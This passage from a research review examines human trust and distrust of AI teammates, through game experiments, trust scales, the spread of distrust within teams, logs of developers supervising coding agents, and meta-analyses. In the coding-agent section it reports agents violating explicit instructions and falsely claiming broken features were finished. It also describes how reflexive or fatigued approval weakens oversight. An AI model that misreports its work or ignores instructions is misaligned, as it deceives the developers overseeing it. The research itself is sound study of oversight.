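A player in these games can reward cooperation and punish defection with her next move. In some games she can also withdraw, for example by hunting a hare or rejecting an unfair offer. She cannot overrule her partner's move, approve it in advance or give the partner a rule to follow. The closest thing to directability is the player's ability to suggest a plan to S# by sending a proposal. S# considered a plan if the plan might reach the algorithm's payoff target, and gave less weight to proposals from partners who had not kept to their earlier ones. The final study did not separate the effect of these proposals from that of S#'s own messages.

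Letting players reward and punish each other can reduce the machine penalty, people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with humans. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, had nearly 2,000 people play a repeated public goods game, in which players contribute to a pool that benefits the whole group. Peer rewards and peer punishments each increased cooperation with supposed machines, but only the two together eliminated the penalty. The combination was especially effective with supposed machines but inefficient with supposed humans, so it may not suit a group that contains both.

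These experiments also provide little evidence about how often people check on their partners. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, players saw their partner's last move automatically. This makes the monitoring cost in Han and colleagues' model zero, so researchers cannot distinguish a player who trusts her partner from one who would have checked every round. Hafızoğlu and Sen came closest to measuring vigilance, because the extra words were a costly protection against a partner who might do too little, but they did not show what the partner had done. Experimenters could charge players to see the last move, as Goeschl and Jarke did in games between people. They could then test whether players check a partner they know is a machine more often than a human one, and whether they check less when the machine does what it announced.

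## Questionnaires and interviews about distrust

People's moves in a game rarely show whether they distrust a machine or want to exploit it. Researchers can instead ask people what they expect of the machine, but they have to interpret the answers. If the firefighter gives the robot a low trust score, she may expect it to do harm, or she may not yet know what to expect. More experience with the robot could resolve her uncertainty, but if she expects harm, she needs a reason to stop guarding against it.

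### Whether distrust is more than low trust

On the simplest view, trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale, so more of one always means less of the other. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies argued in 1998 that they are separate dimensions, and that a person can feel both towards the same partner. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, explain the reasoning. Trust comes from expecting a partner to do good and distrust from expecting it to do harm, and lacking the first expectation is not the same as having the second. This allows four combinations, which the firefighter might act on as follows:

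| | Low distrust | High distrust |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | She uses the robot's marks without checking | She uses the robot wherever it helps, but watches its camera and opens some doors |
| Low trust | It is her first day and she has no firm expectations | She searches every room again or switches the robot off |

A single scale from distrust to trust cannot represent high trust combined with high distrust. Lewicki and colleagues described this combination as a relationship in which people pursue opportunities while continually monitoring the risks. *Distrust in (X)AI* (Scharowski and Perrig, 2023), where "XAI" means explainable AI, mentions the wartime cooperation between Roosevelt and Stalin as an example from the literature.

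Scharowski and Perrig also point out that someone may trust ChatGPT to write an email but distrust it to play chess. This is weaker support for two dimensions, because a single scale can also represent it, with a separate level of trust for each task. A better test is whether people both trust and distrust a partner on the same task. The firefighter might feel both if she expects the robot to find most victims but fears that it will overlook one. A defender of the single scale could still reply that she trusts the robot moderately and that a mistake would be serious.

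Schoorman, Mayer and Davis (2007) defended placing trust and distrust on a single scale. They saw little value in treating the two as separate constructs if they are opposites, and held that researchers who studied distrust had merely reversed their questions about trust. There was little evidence for the two-dimensional view. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) cite Vaske's 2016 assessment that work on this view mostly repeated common-sense assumptions instead of testing them.

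### What the most common trust scale measures

The scale by Jian and colleagues has 12 items. Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust. They found that the two sets of answers were strongly opposed, so they treated them as one attitude. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust answers and average all 12. But in 2008, Spain and colleagues found that the items formed two groups.

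Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, repeated the test with AI systems and 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched two short videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and filled in the scale after each. One system worked well and the other failed. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot gave wrong answers, such as that the sky is brown.

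The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well an assumed number of underlying attitudes reproduces the correlations between the answers. They judged the fit by three standard indices:

| Index | Desired value | One attitude | Two attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | At least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |
| SRMR | At most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| RMSEA | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |

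The model with two attitudes, trust and distrust, fitted the answers better on every index but still missed the target for RMSEA. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70. If the two were perfect opposites and people answered without random error, the correlation would be −1. Correcting for the random error implied by the scale's reported reliability gives about −0.77. Both figures come from combined ratings of working and failing systems, which strengthens the correlation. Trust and distrust may have been less closely opposed among people who rated the same video.

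Participants also reported their emotions. Positive feelings correlated with trust at 0.41 but with distrust at only −0.17. Negative feelings correlated with distrust at 0.46 and with trust at −0.32. If distrust were just the opposite of trust, each kind of feeling should have correlated about as strongly with one as with the other, but with the sign reversed.

All of this could still result from the wording of the questions. Scharowski and Perrig explain that careless respondents may overlook that an item is negative and agree with it as they did with the others. According to a 1985 study they cite, careless answers from only 10% of respondents are enough to distort the apparent number of attitudes. People with no strong opinion may also mildly agree with both positive and negative items. The positive and negative items of a widely used questionnaire about how easy a system is to use had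 also formed two groups, but its users were advised to keep treating it as one scale because there was no theoretical reason for two.

Two firefighters might both tick 6 out of 7 for every item, one because she wants to finish quickly and the other because she relies on the robot but is also wary of it. Both score 6 for trust and 6 for distrust. If the researcher reverses the distrust answers and averages all 12 items, both get 4.3, which looks like moderate trust. The combined score hides the second firefighter's mixed attitude, and even with separate scores the researcher cannot tell her apart from the first.

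The correlations with emotions do not rule out this objection, because people who readily agree with positive statements will score higher on both trust and positive feelings. The five distrust items also come first in the scale, so their position could add to the split. A better questionnaire would express both attitudes in both kinds of wording, with items such as "I keep a close eye on this robot" for distrust and "I would not leave this corridor to the robot" for low trust. If the answers grouped by meaning rather than wording, the case for two attitudes would be much stronger. It would be stronger still if, among people with equal trust scores, distrust scores predicted how often they check the robot.

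### Explanations that should make people distrust

Peters and Visser note that explanations have raised trust in some experiments, lowered it in others and made no difference in others, although much research on explainable AI assumes that they raise it. One possible reason for the mixed results is that an explanation can reveal a fault in the system. Distrust is *warranted* when the system is untrustworthy. Peters and Visser therefore want researchers to judge explanations by the warranted distrust they produce as well as the trust.

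Peters and Visser start from the two ways in which reliance goes wrong. Some people ignore a system when it is right, and raising their trust can help. Others follow it when it is wrong, but lowering their trust makes them rely on it less in general, including when it is right. They need to recognise reasons not to rely on it in a particular case. Peters and Visser associate this with a "healthy" distrust that keeps people watchful without making them reject the system.

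They illustrate the problem with an imagined tool that helps people spot a chatbot's errors. Trust scores might fall because users see more errors, stay the same because the tool affects only wariness, or rise because users can now verify what they read. A researcher who measured only trust could not tell from any of these results whether the tool had worked.

But measuring distrust as well doesn't fully solve this problem. A firefighter who suspects every mark will reject right ones along with wrong ones, just as she would if she had little trust. Distrust helps her only if it leads her to check and the check reveals the truth. Good explanations should therefore increase the difference in distrust between a faulty AI and a sound one, and lead people to check the faulty one mainly where it fails. In the baggage-scanner experiment by Wang and colleagues, saliency maps made people agree less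 with a system while it was wrong. This came close to showing such an effect, but the researchers did not measure distrust separately from trust.

### A survey that connects explanations with reliance

Questionnaires can also show how people's opinions of a system's explanations relate to their other opinions of it. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea in May and June 2026. Each respondent chose an AI system they had used and rated statements about it from 1 to 5, with three statements on each topic. The topics included how well the system explained itself, how well the respondent understood it and how much they relied on it.

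Rehman combined the answers on each topic into a score, then used path modelling to estimate a chain of links between the scores. The coefficient for each link is the expected difference in the second score, in standard deviations, between people who differ by one standard deviation in the first but have the same values for any other predictors in that step.

| Link in the chain | Coefficient |
|---|---|
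| Explainability to understanding | 0.349 |
| Understanding to trust | 0.388 |
| Trust to self-rated calibration | 0.631 |
| Self-rated calibration to reliance | 0.600 |

The strength of the whole chain is the product of its links:

0.349 × 0.388 × 0.631 × 0.600 = 0.051.

People who found their system one standard deviation more explainable would be expected to report about a twentieth of a standard deviation more reliance through this chain. The effect is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.075) but very small. Trust was more strongly linked to perceived accuracy (0.492) than to understanding. Explainability was more strongly linked to understanding among people who knew more about AI (0.541) than among those who knew less (0.156).

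The direction of the arrows in such a model comes from theory, and the data cannot confirm it. Trust is the only predictor of self-rated calibration in Rehman's model, so the coefficient of 0.631 is just the correlation between the two scores and would be the same if the arrow were reversed. It cannot show whether trusting a system makes people feel able to judge it or results from that feeling. Rehman adds that people who trust a system too much may also be confident that their trust is justified. The survey did not record how accurate the systems were or how people behaved when using them.

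Differences between people at one moment also do not show how one person changes. Users of systems that explain their behaviour well could trust them more on average, even if each user's trust falls whenever an explanation exposes a mistake. People may also be unlikely to choose a system they have abandoned for such a survey, which would leave out much of the distrust. Rehman did not include any negatively worded items. This avoids the confusion that such items can cause, but people who tend to agree with everything will then score high on every topic, which strengthens the correlations between topics.

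### What people say about losing trust

Interviews can reveal reasons for distrust that a researcher did not think to put in a questionnaire. Dorton and Harper (2022), in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, asked about specific incidents that had affected people's trust in AI used for intelligence work. In ten cases, people gained or lost trust depending on whether users or subject experts had helped develop the system. They had formed a view of it before seeing what it could do. Giving users or experts a say in the system's design might address this kind of distrust, but explaining a single output would not.

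*The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports on interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots. The pilots saw themselves as parents of a machine teammate that was still developing. They would feel responsible for what it did and might still trust it after it acted unethically. Once they considered it mature, they would probably lose trust in it for the same actions. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had processed the situation, though they doubted they could. Whether people see an error as a violation may therefore depend on whether they still think of themselves as the AI's supervisors.

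People's feelings about an AI can also differ from their judgement of it. HCL Review's *The Hidden Cost of Trust Misalignment* describes a field study in a software company whose members showed full trust, full distrust, "uncomfortable trust" or "blind trust". Someone with uncomfortable trust might think that a system works well but still feel uneasy about it. This resembles the mixed attitude that Lewicki and colleagues described, but the split is between thought and emotion, so it does not show that trust and distrust are separate dimensions.

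*The evolution of trust research in human-AI teams*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, summarises several studies, including one by Duan and colleagues (2024) on how trust in these teams evolves over time. People tended to be confident in an AI's technical abilities but remained sceptical about the social side of tasks.

### How distrust spreads between teammates

A firefighter may distrust a robot she has never used because a colleague told her it missed a victim. In *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams of humans and AI about how they reacted when a human or AI teammate spread trust or distrust of an AI teammate. Participants were more likely to adopt either attitude when they considered the teammate who spread it trustworthy. The researchers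 attributed this to both social and cognitive processes, meaning that people may go along with a teammate they respect, or treat what the teammate says as evidence about the AI.

Zhou et al. (2023), some of whom also conducted the interviews, had analysed a simulated drone mission designed to study this kind of spread. In the mission, a human, or a supposed AI that a researcher controlled, expressed trust or distrust through messages and behaviour. Zhou et al. wanted to measure trust in real time from the team's activity, without stopping the mission for a questionnaire.

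In a later experiment, Duan et al. had 40 participants fly simulated reconnaissance missions in linked pairs of teams, each with two people and an AI. Distrust of an AI teammate spread more easily than trust, both within and between teams. People based their views of their own AI on working with it, but negative word of mouth more easily swayed their views of the other team's AI. Participants also favoured their own team when deciding whom to believe. Forty people make at most ten pairs of teams, so the experiment needs repeating with more pairs.

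*TIP* (2023) is a mathematical model of trust in teams with several people and robots. In the model, people update their trust from a teammate's experience as well as their own. A simple extension of Guo and Yang's beta model shows how this could produce the pattern that Duan et al. found. Suppose the firefighter again starts with a trust of 0.60 (α = 3, β = 2). She adds 1 to α for each success she sees herself and 3 to β for each failure. When a colleague tells her about a success or failure, she multiplies the 1 or 3 by her trust in the colleague before adding it.

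| What she hears | From a colleague she trusts (0.8) | From a colleague she hardly trusts (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| The robot marked a room correctly | Trust rises to 0.66 | Trust rises to 0.62 |
| The robot marked a room wrongly | Trust falls to 0.41 | Trust falls to 0.54 |

Bad news changes her trust more than good news because she gives failures more weight, and either kind changes it more when it comes from a colleague she trusts. Word of mouth, unlike direct experience, can also lead her to count one mistake several times. If three trusted colleagues tell her about the same mistake and she takes it for three, her trust falls to 0.25. A shared record showing which room each report concerned would prevent this, so transparency can help a team even when it adds no new information about the robot.

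*Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* (Renata and Lee, 2026) describes a simulation that combined team conversations, each member's own experience with the automation and the way people take turns to speak. Although teammates talked to each other, their trust did not converge over time, which was consistent with data from real people. Small differences could lead to quite different levels of trust. For long missions such as deep-space exploration, Renata and Lee suggest structured debriefs or shared displays of feedback to keep members' trust in line with how the automation performs, but neither would help much if the team agreed on a mistaken view.

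Team members do not always state their distrust, but it may show in how they speak. In *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025), 42 people played a resource allocation game with an AI and a teammate whom the researchers had trained to express high, neutral or low trust. Copying of others' words was more common when trust was lower, which the researchers interpret as a response to uncertainty. Someone reading the team's messages could therefore mistake doubt for agreement.

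Distrust of one AI may also spread to others. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) describes two competing views. People may treat several agents as a single system, so that one agent's failure lowers trust in all of them, or they may judge each agent separately. The study looked for both patterns in individuals, and for a third in which one agent looks better because the other looks worse. If people differ in this way, replacing a faulty robot may restore one firefighter's trust but not another's.

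### What people do when they distrust a teammate

Checking more often is the response that best fits the idea of distrust as vigilance. In a 2006 study of online banking, Benamati and colleagues measured only whether customers intended to use the service. They later suggested that the amount of monitoring might be a better outcome to measure for distrust. A customer who checks every statement may still use the bank, just as the firefighter can open every marked door and keep working with the robot. Transparency makes checking easier, and over time the checks can show the firefighter whether her distrust was warranted.

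A person who distrusts the AI can override it only if it is directable. A firefighter who can send the robot back to a dusty room can limit her distrust to that room. Without that control, she may have to work around the robot by searching the corridor herself or asking a colleague to do it. People in Hafızoğlu and Sen's transcription game similarly kept doing more than half of the work after an earlier agent had let them down. Working around a teammate is safe but wasteful, and it gives the person little chance to discover that the teammate has improved.

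Warning others takes the least effort and can affect people who have no experience with the AI. A warning is useful if the fault is real and the warning is specific, for example that the robot misreads dusty rooms. A colleague who hears only that the robot is "unreliable" doesn't know which marks to check and may stop using it altogether. She then won't learn from experience whether the warning is right, and may pass it on to the next team.

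## Records of how people supervise deployed coding agents

Software logs record how people treated a teammate they distrusted, whereas in interviews people may misremember this or leave things out. Coding agents, which are AI systems that read and change a program's files, run commands and test the results, leave especially detailed logs. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). They therefore have far more experience of their teammate than participants in most experiments get.

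### Four ways to direct a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to stop a website from logging people out too early. She can direct it in four main ways:

- She can approve single actions. The agent pauses before it edits a file or runs a command, and she allows or refuses that step.
- She can approve a plan. The agent first describes what it intends to change, and she accepts this or asks for something different.
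- She can interrupt. If she sees the agent rewriting the whole login system, she stops it.
- She can set standing permissions. She decides in advance which actions need no approval, such as running tests, or switches approval off altogether.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects and asked them to draw a diagram of how they supervise. Developers often revised a plan several times before the agent wrote any code. While the agent worked, they either monitored it or turned to something else, such as another agent or YouTube. They then reviewed the result and either told the agent what to correct or fixed it themselves. Some also wrote what they had learned into a file that guides the agent in later tasks, which is a form of process control.

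Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit discussions, in which developers said that a detailed plan let them leave the agent to work unmonitored. A developer who approves everything without looking may therefore have done much of her supervising at the planning stage.

People mostly decide what to do and let the agent decide how to do it. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that users made about 70% of the planning decisions but 20% of the decisions about execution, such as which files to change.

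### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of *turns* (the stretches of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop) among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

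Automatic approval and interruptions can rise together because refusing a step and interrupting are alternative ways to stop the agent. A developer who approves every step can refuse a bad command, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns approval off, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent in the middle of a task. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The game-theoretic models treat trust as checking less often, but these users have partly replaced one kind of checking with another.

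But more interruptions do not necessarily mean that users are watching more closely. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other reasons included already having enough help (7%) and wanting to do the next step themselves (7%).

Longer turns also give people more occasions to interrupt. If a user has a 0.5% chance of interrupting at each action, regardless of her experience, she will interrupt 4.9% of turns that would otherwise last 10 actions and 9.5% of those that would last 20. The rate nearly doubles without any change in her vigilance. Turns seem to be longer for people who know their subject. Anthropic found that each prompt set off about 5 actions in sessions with novices and 12 in sessions with experts, though it rated expertise at the task rather than experience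 with the agent.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it used Claude to classify the reasons for interruptions because privacy rules kept staff from reading the transcripts. Independent logs support some of its findings. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about 4.5% of turns. This rate was stable over time, even though the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months. *SWE-chat* measured the rate over calendar time rather than by each user's experience, so its result does not contradict the rise from 5% to 9% that Anthropic found.

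The two sets of logs differ in how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic reported that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent asked such questions in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. The users in their logs had published their sessions, so they are unlikely to be typical and may have had different tasks or habits.

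Interruptions are also a small part of supervision. In the same logs, developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, so most developers who objected let the agent finish first.

### Why developers reject plans more often than single actions

Claude Code users accepted 97% of requests to approve a single action but rejected 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects many people approve single actions by reflex. It published the figures to justify a new default that doesn't require users to approve each action, so it had a reason to emphasise the old default's weaknesses.

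A perfectly attentive developer will accept 97 requests in 100 if 97 are harmless, so an acceptance rate of 97% does not by itself show that people are careless. To judge that, we need to know which requests they refuse, as with the two firefighters who each accepted 80 of the robot's marks.

Developers may examine plans more closely because plans contain more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval requests and shows that plans and previews of file changes contain the most information, while the usual request for a single action shows only a one-line command. It can be impossible to judge a command from that line alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

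Plans also cover decisions that people prefer to make themselves. The developer with the login problem probably cares whether the agent changes the time limit or redesigns the login page, but not which command it uses to search the files. Rejecting a plan also wastes little effort, because the agent has not yet done the work. She may reject a reasonable plan because reading it made her realise what she wanted. The 39% therefore includes ordinary revisions and is not the share of plans in which users found a mistake. It also does not show that users rejected the right plans, since people in the planning experiment by He and colleagues believed most flawed plans and made some good ones worse.

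A developer can review an agent's code carefully and still approve the agent's actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other respondents was 67%, and the difference was not significant. Reviewing the code afterwards cannot replace checking the actions, because an agent can read a file of passwords or delete data without leaving a trace in the code.

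People who inspected *diffs*, which show changes line by line, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check before they approve. Another possible explanation is that careful people both inspect diffs and review actions closely.

### Whether the records show growing trust

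Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust". Some developers describe their own experience this way. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Many said they had started with simple tasks and gradually handed over harder ones. One compared this to using Google Maps first for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. But more than half of those surveyed said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work.

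In an independent survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 31.8% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they supervise an agent less closely after it has performed reliably. This is direct evidence of growing trust, but it comes from a minority of respondents.

If developers were learning where agents are reliable, they would probably give agents more autonomy in some activities than in others. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation, and differences between activities only 2%. The differences between developers resemble the lasting personal differences in trust that Fer and colleagues found among people searching images for soldiers. Some of the remaining 70% could still reflect learning, if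 developers have reached different conclusions about where their agents do well.

#### Fatigue

Developers may also stop reading permission requests because there are too many. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what users want, because it may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline. Reviewers in a study commissioned by Anthropic also paid less attention as requests accumulated.

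Fatigue from reviewing agents' actions can lead to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of these incidents, and in 80 of those the user had approved actions automatically. Such reports cannot be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to damage, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

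Knowing about the risks does not seem to prevent developers from approving agents' actions without close review. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could lead people both to hear of more problems and to tire of approval requests.

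Interruptions could have risen whether developers switched approval off out of trust or out of fatigue, so the rise does not show which was responsible.

#### Better models

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and counted how often developers objected to what an agent had done. Objections per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Better models are a plausible cause, but developers also have less reason to check an agent that makes fewer mistakes, and those who check less find less to object to. A shift towards command-line sessions could also explain part of the decline, because these were more common later in the period and had fewer objections per message than sessions in a code editor (0.051 against 0.132).

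Agents' violations of explicit instructions and false reports about their own work, such as saying that a broken feature was finished, also made up a growing share of the problems. Someone who relies on the agent's own summary will find it hard to notice a false report. Tang and colleagues found that the log showed only 9% of problems being solved, and in 91% of those cases the developer had to object first.

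Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with people stepping in less when the agent does better. Anthropic doubts that better models fully explain the change, because the longest turns grew steadily, from under 25 minutes to over 45, rather than jumping with each new model. But better models could still produce steady growth if users need weeks to discover what each one can do.

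The comparison of new and experienced users has a related weakness, because it included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those who reached 750 sessions must have done so months later, when the models may have been better. Comparing new and experienced users in the same week would help separate the effect of experience from that of the model.

#### Easier tasks

The tasks people give coding agents do not seem to have become more trivial on average. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and this value rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. However, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. A developer may feel safer leaving an agent alone with a report than with a live website, so this shift in work could have contributed to the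 rise in automatic approval.

In Anthropic's records of other companies' agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic notes that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Harder tasks can therefore lead people to approve more actions automatically, even if they trust the agent no more than before.

#### Settings and defaults

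New Claude Code users at the time of the February study had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Part of the rise in automatic approval may therefore come from people discovering a setting they would have chosen on the first day. Someone who clicked "don't ask again" in a hurry may also go on approving commands for months without making another decision. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, according to Anthropic, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

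On 14 August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking for approval of each action by default in new sessions on its individual and team plans, except for users who had chosen another default. Any later rise in automatic approval will be weak evidence about trust, because many users will have it simply by not changing their settings.

#### Departure of dissatisfied users

The share of users who approve automatically can rise with experience even if nobody changes their habits, because some users leave. Suppose that 20 out of 100 new users always approve automatically and 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 find the agent tiresome and leave, the share who approve automatically doubles to 40%.

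Some evidence suggests that dissatisfied users give up. Anthropic found that when a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. However, users who abandon a session may still return, and the novices were new to the subject rather than to Claude Code. Surveys of current users also leave out people who have stopped using agents. To measure how much departures matter, researchers would have to follow the same users from their first session, including those who leave.

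#### Limits on the damage

A developer may also approve actions automatically because she has limited the damage a mistake can do. Many developers run agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts which files and systems the agent can reach. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. They may rely on the agent more without trusting it more, like the firefighter who lets the robot try because she can call it back.

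Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned more reliable work, and 59% mentioned limits on what the agent may do, a clearer view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its mistakes. One developer said they would give an agent broad freedom if it could not easily cause "a large, silent failure".

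## Reviews and meta-analyses of the research

The logs of coding agents cover thousands of people, but they can't show whether a change in behaviour was caused by trust, fatigue, better models or a changed default. Experiments can separate these causes, but many experiments on AI teammates had fewer than 50 participants and could easily miss a modest effect. A *meta-analysis* averages the results of many studies, which is more precise than relying on any one of them, and estimates how much the results differ beyond chance. The average is hard to interpret if the studies measured different things, which is a serious problem in research on human-AI teams.

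### Explainability and trust in 90 studies

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both explainability and trust. They kept 90 studies out of 1,305 records, focusing on AI that does not generate text or images. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

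The narrow confidence interval applies only to the average. About 78% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies. The reported variance of 0.009 gives the underlying correlations a standard deviation of about 0.095, so most of them should lie between 0.01 and 0.38. The link between explanations and trust is therefore close to zero in some settings and about twice the average in others.

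Atf and Lewis did not test what makes the correlation stronger or weaker, although they recorded features that might, such as the format of the explanations (interactive dashboards in 40 studies, narrative in 25). The reliability of the AI would be a more useful feature to compare. Suppose half of the studies had used reliable systems and found a correlation of 0.3, while the other half had used unreliable ones and found 0.1. The average and spread would be close to those Atf and Lewis report, and explanations would be helping people tell reliable systems from unreliable ones. But the figures would fit equally well if reliability made no difference and the spread came from something else, such as the type of explanation. The pooled correlation therefore cannot show whether explanations help people check an AI or merely persuade them.

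It also does not show the direction of the influence, since people who already trust a system may rate its explanations more highly. And it does not show whether people relied on the systems more, because 60 of the 90 studies measured trust by questionnaire. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

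Atf and Lewis report the average correlation in their meta-analysis as 0.196 in one place and 0.194 in another, and call it both "moderate" and "weak". They also list 30 of the 90 studies as using qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and it is unclear how those studies produced correlations. A weak positive link is still believable, given the mixed results of individual experiments with AI teammates that explain their behaviour.

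### When people and AI do better together

A person can do better with an AI's help than alone and still do no better than the AI alone. In the earlier example, the firefighter who rejected one of the robot's marks in five at random judged 68 rooms out of 100 correctly. Suppose she would have judged 60 correctly by herself. She then gained eight rooms with the robot's help, but she would have gained 20 by accepting every mark. Researchers call an improvement over the person alone *augmentation*, and an improvement over whichever of the two does better alone *synergy*.

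Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but not better than whichever of the two did best alone. Combinations did better than the best partner alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI outperformed people. This may be because people who know a task better than the AI can also recognise its mistakes.

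The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), with results up to October 2026. AI agents searched the literature, selected the papers and extracted the numbers. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the experiments | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
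| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A difference of 0.53 means that the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. The shortfall against the better partner has a 95% confidence interval of −0.52 to −0.18, which includes the 2024 figure, so there is no clear evidence that synergy has become rarer. Synergy has not become common either, although the two analyses share almost no studies and the AI has improved greatly. The newer shortfall comes from a small part of the research, as Vaccaro and colleagues count only 54 experiments that tested the AI alone, compared with 451 that tested people alone.

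People gained more from working with an AI that explained itself (p = 0.002). This finding concerns augmentation, so it is ambiguous in the same way as the link between explainability and trust. In decision tasks, the AI alone did significantly better than people alone. Anything that makes people follow such an AI more often will improve their results, even an explanation with no useful content. Dividing the work had a less ambiguous benefit, as both augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031) were higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task. But Vaccaro and colleagues compared many features across different experiments without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they treat these findings as hypotheses to test.

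Neither analysis combines results on trust across studies or gives an average effect of letting people direct the AI. The 2026 analysis also excludes rule-based aids and "AI" partners that a hidden researcher controls, which rules out many of the teammate experiments described earlier. A 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues estimated how features of the person, the robot and the surroundings relate to trust in robots, but it predates agents that people can instruct in ordinary language.

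### Mostly one person, one AI and a game

Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, searched for experiments published before April 2025 that used the term "human-AI team" in their title or keywords. Of the 252 relevant papers they could read, 111 used the term only to refer to the performance of a system that included people and AI, and gave no other details about the team. They analysed 54 studies from 53 papers; four other experiments contained no AI.

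These studies contained 58 team set-ups, 34 of which paired one person with one AI. Games were the most common task (16 studies), followed by classifying objects (12). In 18 studies, the person accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation and made the final decision, which makes the AI closer to an adviser than to a teammate with its own part of the work. None of the studies had people and AI negotiate over conflicting interests, so the cooperation games played for money belong to a largely separate literature.

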